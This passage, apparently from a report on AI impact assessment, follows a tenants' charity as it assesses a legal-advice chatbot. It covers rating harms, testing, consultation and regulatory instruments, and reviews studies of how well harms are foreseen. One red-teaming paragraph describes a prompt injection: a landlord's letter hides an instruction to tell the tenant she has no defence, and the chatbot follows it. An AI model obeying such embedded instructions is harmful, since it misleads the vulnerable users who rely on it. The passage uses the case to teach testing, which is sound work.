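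The simplest remedy is to use figures where they exist. If the charity expects 300 delayed deposits and two lost homes a year, it can record both numbers and let the trustees debate which matters more. It will have no reliable figures for rare harms. In such cases, many assessors keep likelihood and severity separate and add a rule, for example that any harm in the top two severity levels needs a measure against it and a named approver, however unlikely it is. The carbon monoxide case would get attention under that rule.

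The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts* follows the United Nations principles on business and human rights in dividing severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether those people can be restored to their earlier position). A missed eviction deadline, for example, affects few people, but the harm is grave and a tenant may never get the flat back. A delayed deposit affects more people and is easier to put right.

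Another approach is to rate the risk to each human right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers applying for EU funding. It rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on likelihood, the number of people exposed, gravity and how hard the harm would be to put right (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method doesn't use numerical scores or average the ratings, so a low risk to privacy can't mask a serious risk to someone's home. A free tool from the Catalan data protection authority likewise rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

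These methods still rely on judgement. An assessor has to decide that a medium likelihood and a very high gravity make a high risk, and another assessor might decide otherwise. But readers can see that decision and dispute it, which is harder when they are given only a numerical score, such as 9.

### Choosing measures

The charity now decides what to do about each harm, starting with the worst. To prevent a missed deadline, it could stop the chatbot from giving deadlines and send users to the form with fixed rules, have an adviser check every answer about eviction, or put a warning at the top of the page. The warning is the cheapest measure but probably the weakest, since a frightened tenant is likely to scroll past it. The first option removes the hazard, while the other two depend on someone noticing a mistake.

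For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, users and experts on AI in sensitive fields such as policing and public benefits. It found that many organisations rely heavily on human oversight. FRA warns that oversight can't be the only safeguard, partly because people tend to trust a system's output too much. An adviser who has approved 200 correct answers may not read the next one closely.

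Measures to reduce harm can also create hazards. If every question about eviction goes to an adviser, the phone queue that the chatbot was meant to shorten gets longer. The charity therefore has to run its measures through the same exercises as the original plan. It records them in what the Turing Institute calls an impact mitigation plan, which names the person responsible for each task. A task such as keeping the guides up to date does little good unless someone is responsible for it and there is money for it after March.

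### Testing the chatbot

An *evaluation* is a planned test of how a model or application behaves. The charity takes 400 questions from old call records, has housing lawyers write the correct answers, and compares these with the chatbot's. The chatbot gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. But 20 of the 400 questions came from tenants whose landlord lives in the building, and the chatbot gets 8 of those wrong. That is an error rate of 40%, compared with about 3% for everyone else. The charity would have missed this if it had looked only at the overall rate. It could compare the two groups because someone had recorded where each landlord lived.

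Evaluations are good for measuring known problems and comparing versions of a system, but they can't measure a problem that nobody put in the test. The old call records also come from people who got through on the phone during office hours, and people who use a chatbot at night may have different questions.

In *red-teaming*, people, or programs acting for them, look for failures by trying to make the system behave harmfully. One tester poses as a landlord's solicitor and keeps pressing the chatbot for a legal way to change the locks. Another pastes in a landlord's letter containing a hidden instruction to tell the tenant she has no defence, and the chatbot follows it. A single successful attempt proves that a failure is possible and usually shows how to reproduce it, which helps whoever has to fix it.

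Having testers try to make a system fail doesn't show how often it will fail in use. If testers get a tenant advice chatbot to give harmful answers in 30 of 200 attempts, the 15% reflects their skill and persistence, and few tenants will behave as they did. If the testers find nothing, they may have been unlucky or had too little time. They also need to know something about the subject. A security expert who has never dealt with an eviction will probably find a hidden instruction but miss advice to stop paying rent, which sounds sensible and could get a tenant evicted.

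The last test is a trial run in which the system's answers aren't used. Engineers often call this running in shadow mode, and hospitals call it a silent trial. For two weeks, advisers answer about 460 calls as usual. Staff then give the callers' questions to the chatbot and compare its answers, which no caller sees, with the advisers'. The charity learns that many callers don't know whether the letter they have received is a formal notice, whereas the 400 test questions had always made that clear.

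A trial run uses the real mix of questions but doesn't show how people would react to the answers, such as whether a tenant would believe a wrong one or give up on phoning an adviser because the chatbot sounded certain. When an adviser and the chatbot disagree, the adviser may be wrong. The trial can also put callers at risk if it sends their addresses and medical details to the supplier, so staff should remove these details first. A system that passes every test can still cause harms that the tests couldn't detect.

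### Consulting affected people

So far the charity's staff have mostly imagined the harms on tenants' behalf. In a *consultation*, they ask the tenants themselves. The charity pays a dozen tenants, some of whom have been evicted, to try the chatbot. Several won't type in their address because they think their landlord might find out, so the charity can't assume the chatbot will have that information. Two are live-in carers whose employer is also their landlord. They may lose their jobs if they complain about the damp, a risk nobody at the charity had thought of.

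Consultation can reveal harms and priorities that outsiders would miss. It is much less useful for finding technical faults, since tenants consulted about a charity's chatbot can't be expected to know that it misreads dates. Those who attend are also people the charity knows how to reach and who have time to come. A tenant who works two jobs and gave up on the phone queue may be more at risk and less likely to attend.

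How much a consultation can change depends on when it happens. People find it easier to react to a working chatbot than to a description of one, but by the time one exists, the charity has spent most of the money. It would do better to ask tenants twice, first about the 8,000 lost calls and again once there is a chatbot to try. Consulting people doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they say. If the tenants would prefer a fifth adviser, the charity should at least write down why it bought the chatbot instead.

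### Recording who approves

Someone then has to decide whether to launch and sign their name to the decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the UK's Department for Business and Trade, recommends a single point of contact or ownership for each project, and documents that let others follow how the team reached its decisions. The charity's record contains the alternatives it rejected, the harms it found, the test results, the tenants' objections, the remaining risks and the name of the director who accepted them. If a tenant loses her home, she or her lawyer can check the record to see whether the charity had foreseen it.

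A named approver may not be independent. If the director raised the money for the chatbot by promising to launch it by June, she has a reason to find the remaining risks acceptable. The charity could give the decision to its trustees, or ask an outsider to check the assessment first.

The record should also list the changes that would require reconsidering the decision. The Turing Institute distinguishes changes to the project from changes in its surroundings. For example, the supplier might replace the model, or parliament might cut the 14 days to 10. In either case, the earlier tests would no longer reflect the application as it is used.

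### What the main instruments require

The charity devised its own procedure, but several published instruments serve the same purpose. NIST, the US standards agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation describes the context of use and documents how likely and how large each impact is. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead and considers workable alternatives that don't use AI. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

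ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment. It covers when to assess a system, who should do it, which sensitive uses need closer attention, how to document foreseeable misuse, and who approves the result. Organisations seeking certification to a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, must carry out such assessments, and ISO/IEC 42005 helps them do so.

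Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the four main instruments that imposes a legal duty. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy systems in most of the areas the Act classes as high-risk. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe:

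- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

They must then report the results to the authority that supervises the market. Human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list, though the provider has its own duties to test the system and reduce risks. The list doesn't include alternatives to AI or consultation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, notes that Recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders, but a recital explains a law and doesn't create a duty by itself.

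Many of these deployers must already carry out a data protection assessment, and the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, lets them refer to it or copy relevant parts into their fundamental rights impact assessment. Rijo reports that Mantelero's note found that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice, so a deployer who copies too much will repeat that gap. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. It is open to comment until 15 January 2027, and the duty to carry out the assessment applies from 2 December 2027. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, already guides public authorities through the process in five phases.

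The charity's chatbot probably falls outside Article 27, because giving tenants general legal information isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The benefits office's tool for checking claims is probably covered.

HUDERIA is a method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes it as non-binding guidance that public and private bodies may use in whole or in part. It has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with stakeholders, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a biased recruitment system, where the plan might be to adjust the algorithm or add human checks. Users must also reassess as the situation and the technology change.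 The Council's ministers approved the overall methodology in February 2025 and detailed materials for the context analysis, known as COBRA, a year later. These materials help users map a system's context, design and deployment, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42005 | Article 27 | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal duty for certain deployers from December 2027 | Non-binding |
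| Main focus | Managing risk across the whole organisation | Carrying out and documenting an impact assessment | Effects of one deployer's use on fundamental rights | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| How to rate harms | Likelihood and magnitude, on a scale the organisation chooses | Scales the organisation sets | No method in the article | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability |
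| Affected people | Encourages feedback from outside the team | Identifies them and the effects on them | Lists the groups; no duty to consult | Engagement is one of the four elements |

An organisation could meet Article 27 with a much less thorough document than the charity's. It could also follow HUDERIA closely, ignore everything it found, and face no penalty. The law covers deployers who would never assess harms voluntarily, but it requires less than the voluntary methods do.

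### The quality of completed assessments

Evidence on how well organisations carry out these assessments is thin. The closest evidence comes from FRA, which conducted 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the developers or deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. The measures interviewees described didn't systematically match the risks they had identified.

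Article 27 didn't yet apply, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so the results may improve. FRA also asked people what they did rather than grading finished documents. But some interviewees disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk, and a deployer that decides its system isn't high-risk may never begin an assessment.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most approaches to evaluating AI systems also lack empirical evidence that they are usable or effective. They propose that outsiders interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and rate each stage of the work against a written standard. They tried this method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts about it. They found problems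 specific to each system, and the experts were broadly positive about the method. Kim and colleagues call this early evidence and say that larger and longer studies are needed. To find out whether an assessment prevents harm, researchers would have to follow the systems after deployment and compare what happened with what the assessors had predicted.

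## How well do people foresee the harms that occur?

Developers and researchers expect rather different harms from AI, and neither group's expectations closely match the harms in incident databases. This is a rough comparison, based on the warnings developers publish about their models, the lists of risks researchers publish, and databases of harms that reached the news. A direct test would take years, because someone would have to record which harms people expected from many AI applications, then follow each application to see which of those harms happened.

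### What developers and researchers warn about

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using model cards from Hugging Face, which are pages where developers describe their models, including their uses and weaknesses. In July 2024 the platform had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks or limitations. About 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had not filled in that part of the template. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned 37,401 risks, counting repeats.

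Rao and colleagues used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository to represent researchers' expectations, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database to represent harms that occurred. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. The table shows five of these domains.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
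|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' mentions fell into the other two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of recorded incidents, while failures of the system itself made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. The two domains that developers mentioned most therefore accounted for about half of recorded incidents.

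Developers mostly write about what they can see while building and testing a model, such as its inability to handle texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Fraud depends on what other people do with the model later. One model card for a text-to-video model did include the warning that it "outputs realistic faces", but this gives readers little idea of what to guard against. In one recorded incident, fraudsters used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

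Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The figures support this for developers, at least on malicious use. They are less convincing for researchers, because the difference between 17% and 22% is small and the two collections were compiled in very different ways.

### Why the shares are not a hit rate

Suppose the developer of a voice-cloning model lists 25 risks, one of which is that criminals will impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. Over the next year, the model is implicated in ten incidents, all of this kind. The developer foresaw every incident, but comparing percentages would make its foresight look very poor, because fraud made up 4% of the warnings and 100% of the incidents.

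The shares could also match perfectly even if no warning came true, because different harms can fall into the same category. For example, a warning that a translation model may produce sexist sentences and an incident in which a hiring program rejects older applicants both count as discrimination.

Calculating a hit rate requires predictions and outcomes for the same systems. These would show what proportion of the harms that occurred were on the developer's list, and what proportion of the listed harms occurred. Rao and colleagues compared whole collections, so their figures give neither proportion. They also counted repeated mentions, so a paragraph copied by a thousand developers counts a thousand times, although the two largest domains have the same shares in their catalogue of distinct risks.

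The gap for socioeconomic and environmental harm is the hardest to interpret. Researchers mention this harm more than four times as often as it appears among incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this emphasis as forward-looking, because slow harms seldom reach the incident databases. They may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it, because there would be few recorded incidents whether journalists missed the harm or researchers exaggerated it.

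*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) makes the categories more comparable by applying the same labels to companies' risk disclosures and to 1,901 incidents. Its codebook distinguishes companies that write about their own AI from those that write about other people's AI or the technology in general. This distinction matters because a company that warns that "AI can discriminate" has predicted very little about its own hiring software.

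### What happened when a conference asked for predictions

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring papers to include a statement of their possible good and bad effects on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 statements from that year's 1,899 papers.

Together, the researchers raised many concerns. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of the statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and work in 6%. Eighteen statements discussed effects on the media, especially misinformation such as deepfakes, years before generated media became prominent in incident databases.

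Many of the individual statements had little substance. Efficiency was the most common type of impact (30%), and authors sometimes presented it as a benefit without explaining who would gain. Some statements described only benefits, and in a few, authors claimed outright that their work had no negative effects. The conference's guidance offered a ready-made sentence for theoretical papers with no foreseeable consequences, and some authors used it. Only about 10% of the statements mentioned when effects might appear, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term", so most of the predictions would be very hard to prove wrong.

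Nanayakkara and colleagues think that most authors wrote their statements near the end of their research, partly because the conference announced the requirement when much of the work was well advanced. They cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement. An author who thought of a serious harm that late in the research could describe it but could hardly redesign the study.

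For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work. None did so proactively, although 18 could describe unintended consequences of their own research. They usually found out about these afterwards. One learned of a problem from comments on Reddit and changed research topic. Another released a demonstration without expecting many people to try it, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

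The interviewees had no established method for anticipating consequences, and academia rewards fast publication. Some relied on the ethics boards that review research on human participants, but the US rules governing these boards exclude effects on society at large. Others thought their work was unlikely to do harm because they meant it to do good. Twenty interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that some harms come as a surprise because nobody looked for them, not because they were impossible to foresee.

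NeurIPS has since replaced the statement with a checklist that gives authors more guidance. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) note in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that regulations and companies' own frameworks now also require developers to anticipate effects on society. On Hugging Face, however, Rao and colleagues found that the proportion of model cards with a risk section fell from 17% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024. They suspect this is because more developers were adapting existing models and relying on the original cards. Malicious use roughly quadrupled as a share of the distinct risks in the cards, but only to 4%.

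### Software that suggests harms

Several research groups have built software to give developers the method that Do and colleagues' interviewees lacked. AHA!, from 2023, generates short vignettes about a planned system and uses language models or crowd workers to describe how the system's failures could harm different people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes this approach as a way to help developers consider a wider range of consequences.

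*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for people writing prompts for an AI application. It shows them reports of past incidents that resemble their prompt, and draws a branching diagram from the prompt to possible uses, then to the people affected, then to harms. Users can add to the diagram or correct it, which is meant to help them learn to spot harms unaided. According to Katzman and colleagues, Farsight's users also wanted help preventing the harms it showed them.

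RiskLens, a newer tool, starts from past incidents (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026). It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. When a user describes a product, the software ranks the incidents by how much the user might learn from them about it, and a language model writes a scenario in which something similar goes wrong. For an email marketing tool, it recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

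Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens with 21 graduate students and researchers, all familiar with AI. Each participant chose or invented a product, drew a plan for assessing its risks, used the software and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including quality, completeness and confidence. One participant said the first plan had come from "a gut feeling" and that the incident reports made it easier to justify the ratings. However, the study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. People who have just spent an hour or more improving a plan would probably prefer the new version whatever software they used.

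The study's most impressive figures measure how relevant past incidents are to a new product, not how well anyone forecasts harm. An old incident can be relevant even if nothing like it ever happens again. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred RiskLens's recommended incident to that of a simpler text-matching program in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. RiskLens had learned its ranking from relevance ratings that GPT-4o also supplied, so the two were likely to agree, although a human rater reached the same verdict as GPT-4o in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. The figure rose to 91.4% after the developers added 13 features based on participants' comments. By then GPT-4o was applying new criteria drawn from the same comments, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of improvement.

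Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tested a method based on known types of bias, such as training data that leaves out part of the population. They wrote 40 vignettes about biased systems for diagnosing disease or hiring staff, from viewpoints such as those of a patient, applicant, developer or institution. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students at two European universities each read two vignettes and picked up to two likely harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every vignette.

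The study compared answers across five types of bias. When a diagnostic model was too crude to fit its data, 80% of respondents expected harm to the patient's health. When the developers of a hiring system had tested it on unrepresentative data, 72% expected applicants to lose opportunities. These answers are sensible but easy to guess. The evidence that people expect different harms from different biases was strong in only one of the eight combinations of setting and role, which concerned marginalised groups of patients. Four others passed a looser statistical threshold.

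Tantalaki and colleagues describe their results as perceptions of harm and did not check them against harms in real hospitals or companies. A few students chose technology-facilitated violence for stories that contained no violence. The list of harms also left out damage to institutions and society, because such damage is hard to trace to a single design decision. The exercise therefore could not have revealed the slow harms that incident databases miss.

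*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which each team filled in one of three impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. It concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms and reduce them. A study of an imaginary system can't show whether the teams were right, because there are no actual harms to compare with their predictions.

### Are longer lists better forecasts?

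Suppose the tenants' charity launches its chatbot with a list of 60 possible harms. Ten different harms occur in the first year, and six of them were on the list. Now suppose the charity had used software that suggested another 240 harms, and the longer list had included eight of the ten.

The charity would have foreseen 80% of the harms instead of 60%, but the proportion of listed harms that occurred would have fallen from 10% to under 3%. If staff need half an hour to discuss each entry, the work would have grown from 30 hours to 150. That might be worthwhile if one of the two extra harms it foresaw was a tenant losing her home and the charity could have prevented it, but it wouldn't be if staff got so tired of the list that they skimmed the entry about eviction deadlines.

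A list can also cover more harms by being vaguer. "The chatbot may give wrong information" would cover much of what went wrong that year without helping anyone decide what to fix. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that tries to avoid this. The tool instructs a language model to give one risk at a time, in under ten words, with "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as an example of a good one. The good answer is specific enough that a developer could quickly test whether it is true.

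Even a specific list of harms isn't really a forecast unless it includes how likely they are. If the charity gave each of 20 harms a 30% chance of occurring within a year, it could check at the end whether roughly six had occurred. If 15 had, it would know it had been too optimistic. Without probabilities, it can only learn that some listed harms happened and others didn't, which it could have guessed beforehand. Longer lists are more useful as prompts for people who would otherwise overlook something.

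### The dispute over anticipatory ethics

Some philosophers doubt that ethicists should be imagining future harms at all. Alfred Nordmann made a well-known version of this objection about nanotechnology in 2007. In *If and Then*, he criticised arguments that *if* something becomes possible, *then* its consequences demand attention now. He thought people who argue this way end up treating the supposition almost as a fact, and that the imagined future distracts from present problems. For instance, someone might argue that if chatbots come to represent tenants in court, tenants will lose any real chance of a human lawyer, so the charity should start campaigning about it. That campaign could distract the charity from the 8,000 callers a year who still give up waiting.

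Critics also accuse anticipatory ethics of *technological determinism*, the belief that one can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar (2025) accepts that this has been a failing. Early writers about the internet predicted that algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion because the technology made it possible, but what happened was much more complicated. When capable language models arrived, some people expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. Such predictions leave out the institutions around a technology and the odd uses that people find for it.

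Lazar nevertheless thinks it is necessary to anticipate the effects of AI. Progress is fast, new models can reach huge numbers of people through a software update, and the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad. Designers can also still change the systems, though the best time to do so is when they know least about the effects (the Collingridge dilemma). If people wait for harm to appear, it could spread before anyone has a remedy.

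He responds to the critics by proposing that ethicists predict less. They should stay within a *technological horizon*, the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from present AI systems and institutions. Within it, they should look for particular features that make a harm more or less likely, without trying to predict the overall outcome. He gives the example of AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. Large platform companies already hold considerable power over their users, so agents released into that economy would tend to concentrate power further. This tendency is one pressure among many, and new rules or a different design could counteract it.

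Lazar replies to the complaint about distraction that whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another is an empirical question. That seems right for public debate, where concern about one problem can draw people towards another. It is less convincing for a charity with four advisers, where an afternoon spent on hypothetical courtroom chatbots takes advisers away from the phones.

The horizon largely avoids determinism because a hazard only makes an outcome more likely, but this also makes claims harder to test. If power in the agent economy doesn't become more concentrated, Lazar can say that there was pressure towards concentration but something else outweighed it. Testing such a claim would require comparing places where agents spread under different rules.

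People also disagree about where the horizon lies. Lazar suspects that it includes AI capable of transforming nearly every sector of society. He assumes that such systems will resemble today's and arrive in a world that is still broadly familiar, and he accepts that anyone who rejects those assumptions should reject his conclusion too. A critic in Nordmann's tradition could reply that a horizon this wide includes much of the speculation it was supposed to exclude. But that objection doesn't apply to the narrower use of the idea. The benefits office could have worked out from its record of past investigations, without a theory of the future, that the tool would score people with irregular earnings too highly.

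### Did early warnings reduce algorithmic discrimination?

Lazar's main example of a correctly foreseen harm is discrimination by machine learning systems. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would disadvantage minorities, proposed ways to reduce the bias, and argued against deploying systems that nobody could fix. He says that because of these warnings, the resulting harm has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared.

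This is a claim about cause and effect, and Lazar offers no measurement of it. The first difficulty is knowing how much discrimination has occurred. In Rao and colleagues' data, discrimination and toxicity was the largest domain, with 27% of incidents, but a share of press reports can't show whether the total is high or low. A job applicant rarely finds out how a program ranked everyone else, so some of the harm that seems not to have happened may have gone unnoticed.

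It is even harder to know how much harm there would have been without the warnings. Perhaps companies adopted the systems more slowly than researchers expected, or existing discrimination law deterred the worst uses. The original fears may also have been overstated. Each of these would result in the same modest amount of visible harm, and several could be true at once.

Records of harm can't show how well people foresee harms, because they leave out the harms that foresight prevented. In the benefits office, the original setting would wrongly stop payments to 60 of the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings each year. If a manager reads a paper on biased training data and switches to the setting that ignores earnings patterns, only eight would wrongly lose their payments. The office's files would then contain eight complaints and no record of the 52 people the change protected, so a visitor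 reading them might conclude that the paper had been alarmist.

The office could estimate the difference by running the old setting in the background, without acting on its results, and checking the claims it would have stopped. Researchers could compare similar offices that did and didn't change their tools after the warning, though offices that listen to warnings may also be more careful in other ways. No one has measured the size of the effect for AI discrimination in general. Lazar's explanation is believable because it is clear how the research could lead to better systems, but he has no basis for ruling out the alternatives.

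### Judging a warning that people acted on

Katzman and colleagues argue that if a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast will look wrong. They imagine a chatbot for US veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. Planners might foresee that officials will cite heavy use of the chatbot to justify cutting in-person services, and so agree in advance on rules against this. If the services survive, the prediction will have been false even though the planners did their job well.

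For this reason, Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by who took part, how it looked for harms, what it wrote down, whether it acted on what it found, and how it prepared for harms it couldn't prevent. They also want regulators to use the same criteria when deciding whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, so that a developer who skipped a step could be liable for the result.

This is fairer than blaming a team for predictions that it deliberately kept from coming true. But a team can consult widely, document everything and still be bad at foreseeing harm. If outcomes never counted, nobody would find this out, and teams would have an incentive to focus on producing good documentation.

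Outcomes can still test a prediction when a team lists a harm and does nothing about it, because no safeguard interferes. These will often be harms that the team thought unlikely or minor, so they give only a partial picture of its foresight. For the harms it did act on, the safeguard may produce evidence of whether the prediction was right. Suppose the charity sends every question about eviction deadlines to its fixed-rules form, but keeps a private log of the deadline the chatbot would have given. If the log contains 30 wrong deadlines at the end of the year, the warning was sound, even though no tenant missed a deadline.

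## Why does testing before deployment miss some harms?

A team can foresee a harm, test for it and still release a system that causes it. The team may have run too few tests to see a rare failure, or measured the wrong thing. Testing also misses some effects because they arise only once many people use a system and come to rely on it, a problem that predates AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

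A technology becomes hard to change because other things come to depend on it, a process Collingridge called entrenchment. Suppose the benefits office has used its claims tool for three years. It has halved its team of manual checkers, and its payment software can't run without a score for each claim. If the office now learns that the tool treats people with irregular earnings unfairly, it can't simply switch the tool off, as it could have in the first month.

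Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility, rather than trying to predict better. Ideally, people would discover a mistake quickly, fix it cheaply and lose little in the meantime. He therefore preferred small steps, low fixed costs and several open options to large projects that rely on specialised infrastructure. The tenants' charity could follow this advice by paying its supplier monthly, launching the chatbot for repairs only and keeping all four advisers. It would probably pay more per month than under a two-year contract, since flexibility often means giving up economies of scale.

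Experience shows that people can control some technological risks, which the dilemma, taken literally, rules out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often carry familiar risks. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases whose effects scientists already understand. The article counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, except for nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons, although Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. Serious accidents are hard to predict in both industries, but competent organisations run the systems, engineers build in several layers of protection, and there is little political opposition to strict safety rules.

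The article also gives reasons to expect more trouble with AI. Control has been slow and contentious for risks that have a newly discovered cause or depend on how people respond to a technology, and for technologies so varied that one name covers many different things. The article includes AI among these technologies. By this reasoning, teenagers' attachment to chatbots was much harder to foresee than the bias in the benefits office's tool, which has a familiar cause.

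In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Much modern research has a practical purpose from the start, so people can argue about that purpose before anyone can predict the consequences. For example, a tenant can object to software replacing advisers even if the tenant doesn't know the software's error rate. They also say that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" or "late", and that his standards for correctable technology, if taken seriously, might stop people from developing new technologies at all.

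Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge didn't explain how to decide whom a technology affects, or how those people would gain influence over it. This weakens his remedy, because a system is easy to correct in practice only if someone with the power to change it hears from the people it harms. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that he never considered the dilemma insurmountable, and traces the dilemma partly to human decisions and institutions that regulation can change. It adds that AI makes the timing harder, because organisations keep deploying systems in high-stakes settings where they may recognise a problem only after significant harm.

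### Measuring outputs instead of harm

Most published measures of whether an AI system is ethical examine the model or its output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 papers. About 57% concerned the model, 43% its output and 25% the interaction between the user and the output, with some measures falling into more than one group. The HONEST score, for example, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A developer can use it to compare two models, but it does not show who reads the offensive sentences or what happens to those readers afterwards.

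Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 27% of the measures they reviewed came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer could get a score without knowing what score should stop a launch. None of the measures covered technology-facilitated violence, such as a man tracking his former partner through her car's app. The review covers computing research collected up to early 2024, and companies may have better measures that they don't publish. Those companies would also find it hard to trace a measurement to a later harm, because that means following people after they close the program.

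The charity's test measured a 5% error rate for its chatbot, counting every wrong answer the same. But one tenant who gets a wrong deadline might mention it to a friend who knows the law and lose nothing, while another might believe it and lose her flat. An accuracy test would also count a well-written letter about damp as a success, even if the landlord retaliated against the tenant who sent it.

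### Harm that builds up over weeks

Suppose a companion app tells a lonely teenager, "I'm here whenever you want to talk." A reviewer who checks one reply at a time would probably approve the message. But if the app sends something similar every night for three months, the teenager may stop seeing friends, and the reviewer won't see that happen.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a Character.AI persona over several months and died by suicide. They argue that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. Safety evaluation usually takes place turn by turn, so it can miss harm that develops over months.

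Developers can test longer conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations, in which the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable. Such tests can detect safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. They are much less useful for detecting dependence, because a simulated user has no real relationships that could suffer. Researchers would have to study real people for months to observe dependence, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

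### New uses and persistent misusers

Testers mostly examine the uses they know about. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for more kinds of tasks over time and that its users are becoming more diverse. A test set that represented real use at launch will therefore become less representative, even if the model stays the same. Testers can also focus on the most alarming part of a use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations of AI in mental health have focused on emergencies, although people also ask about everyday stress and difficult relationships.

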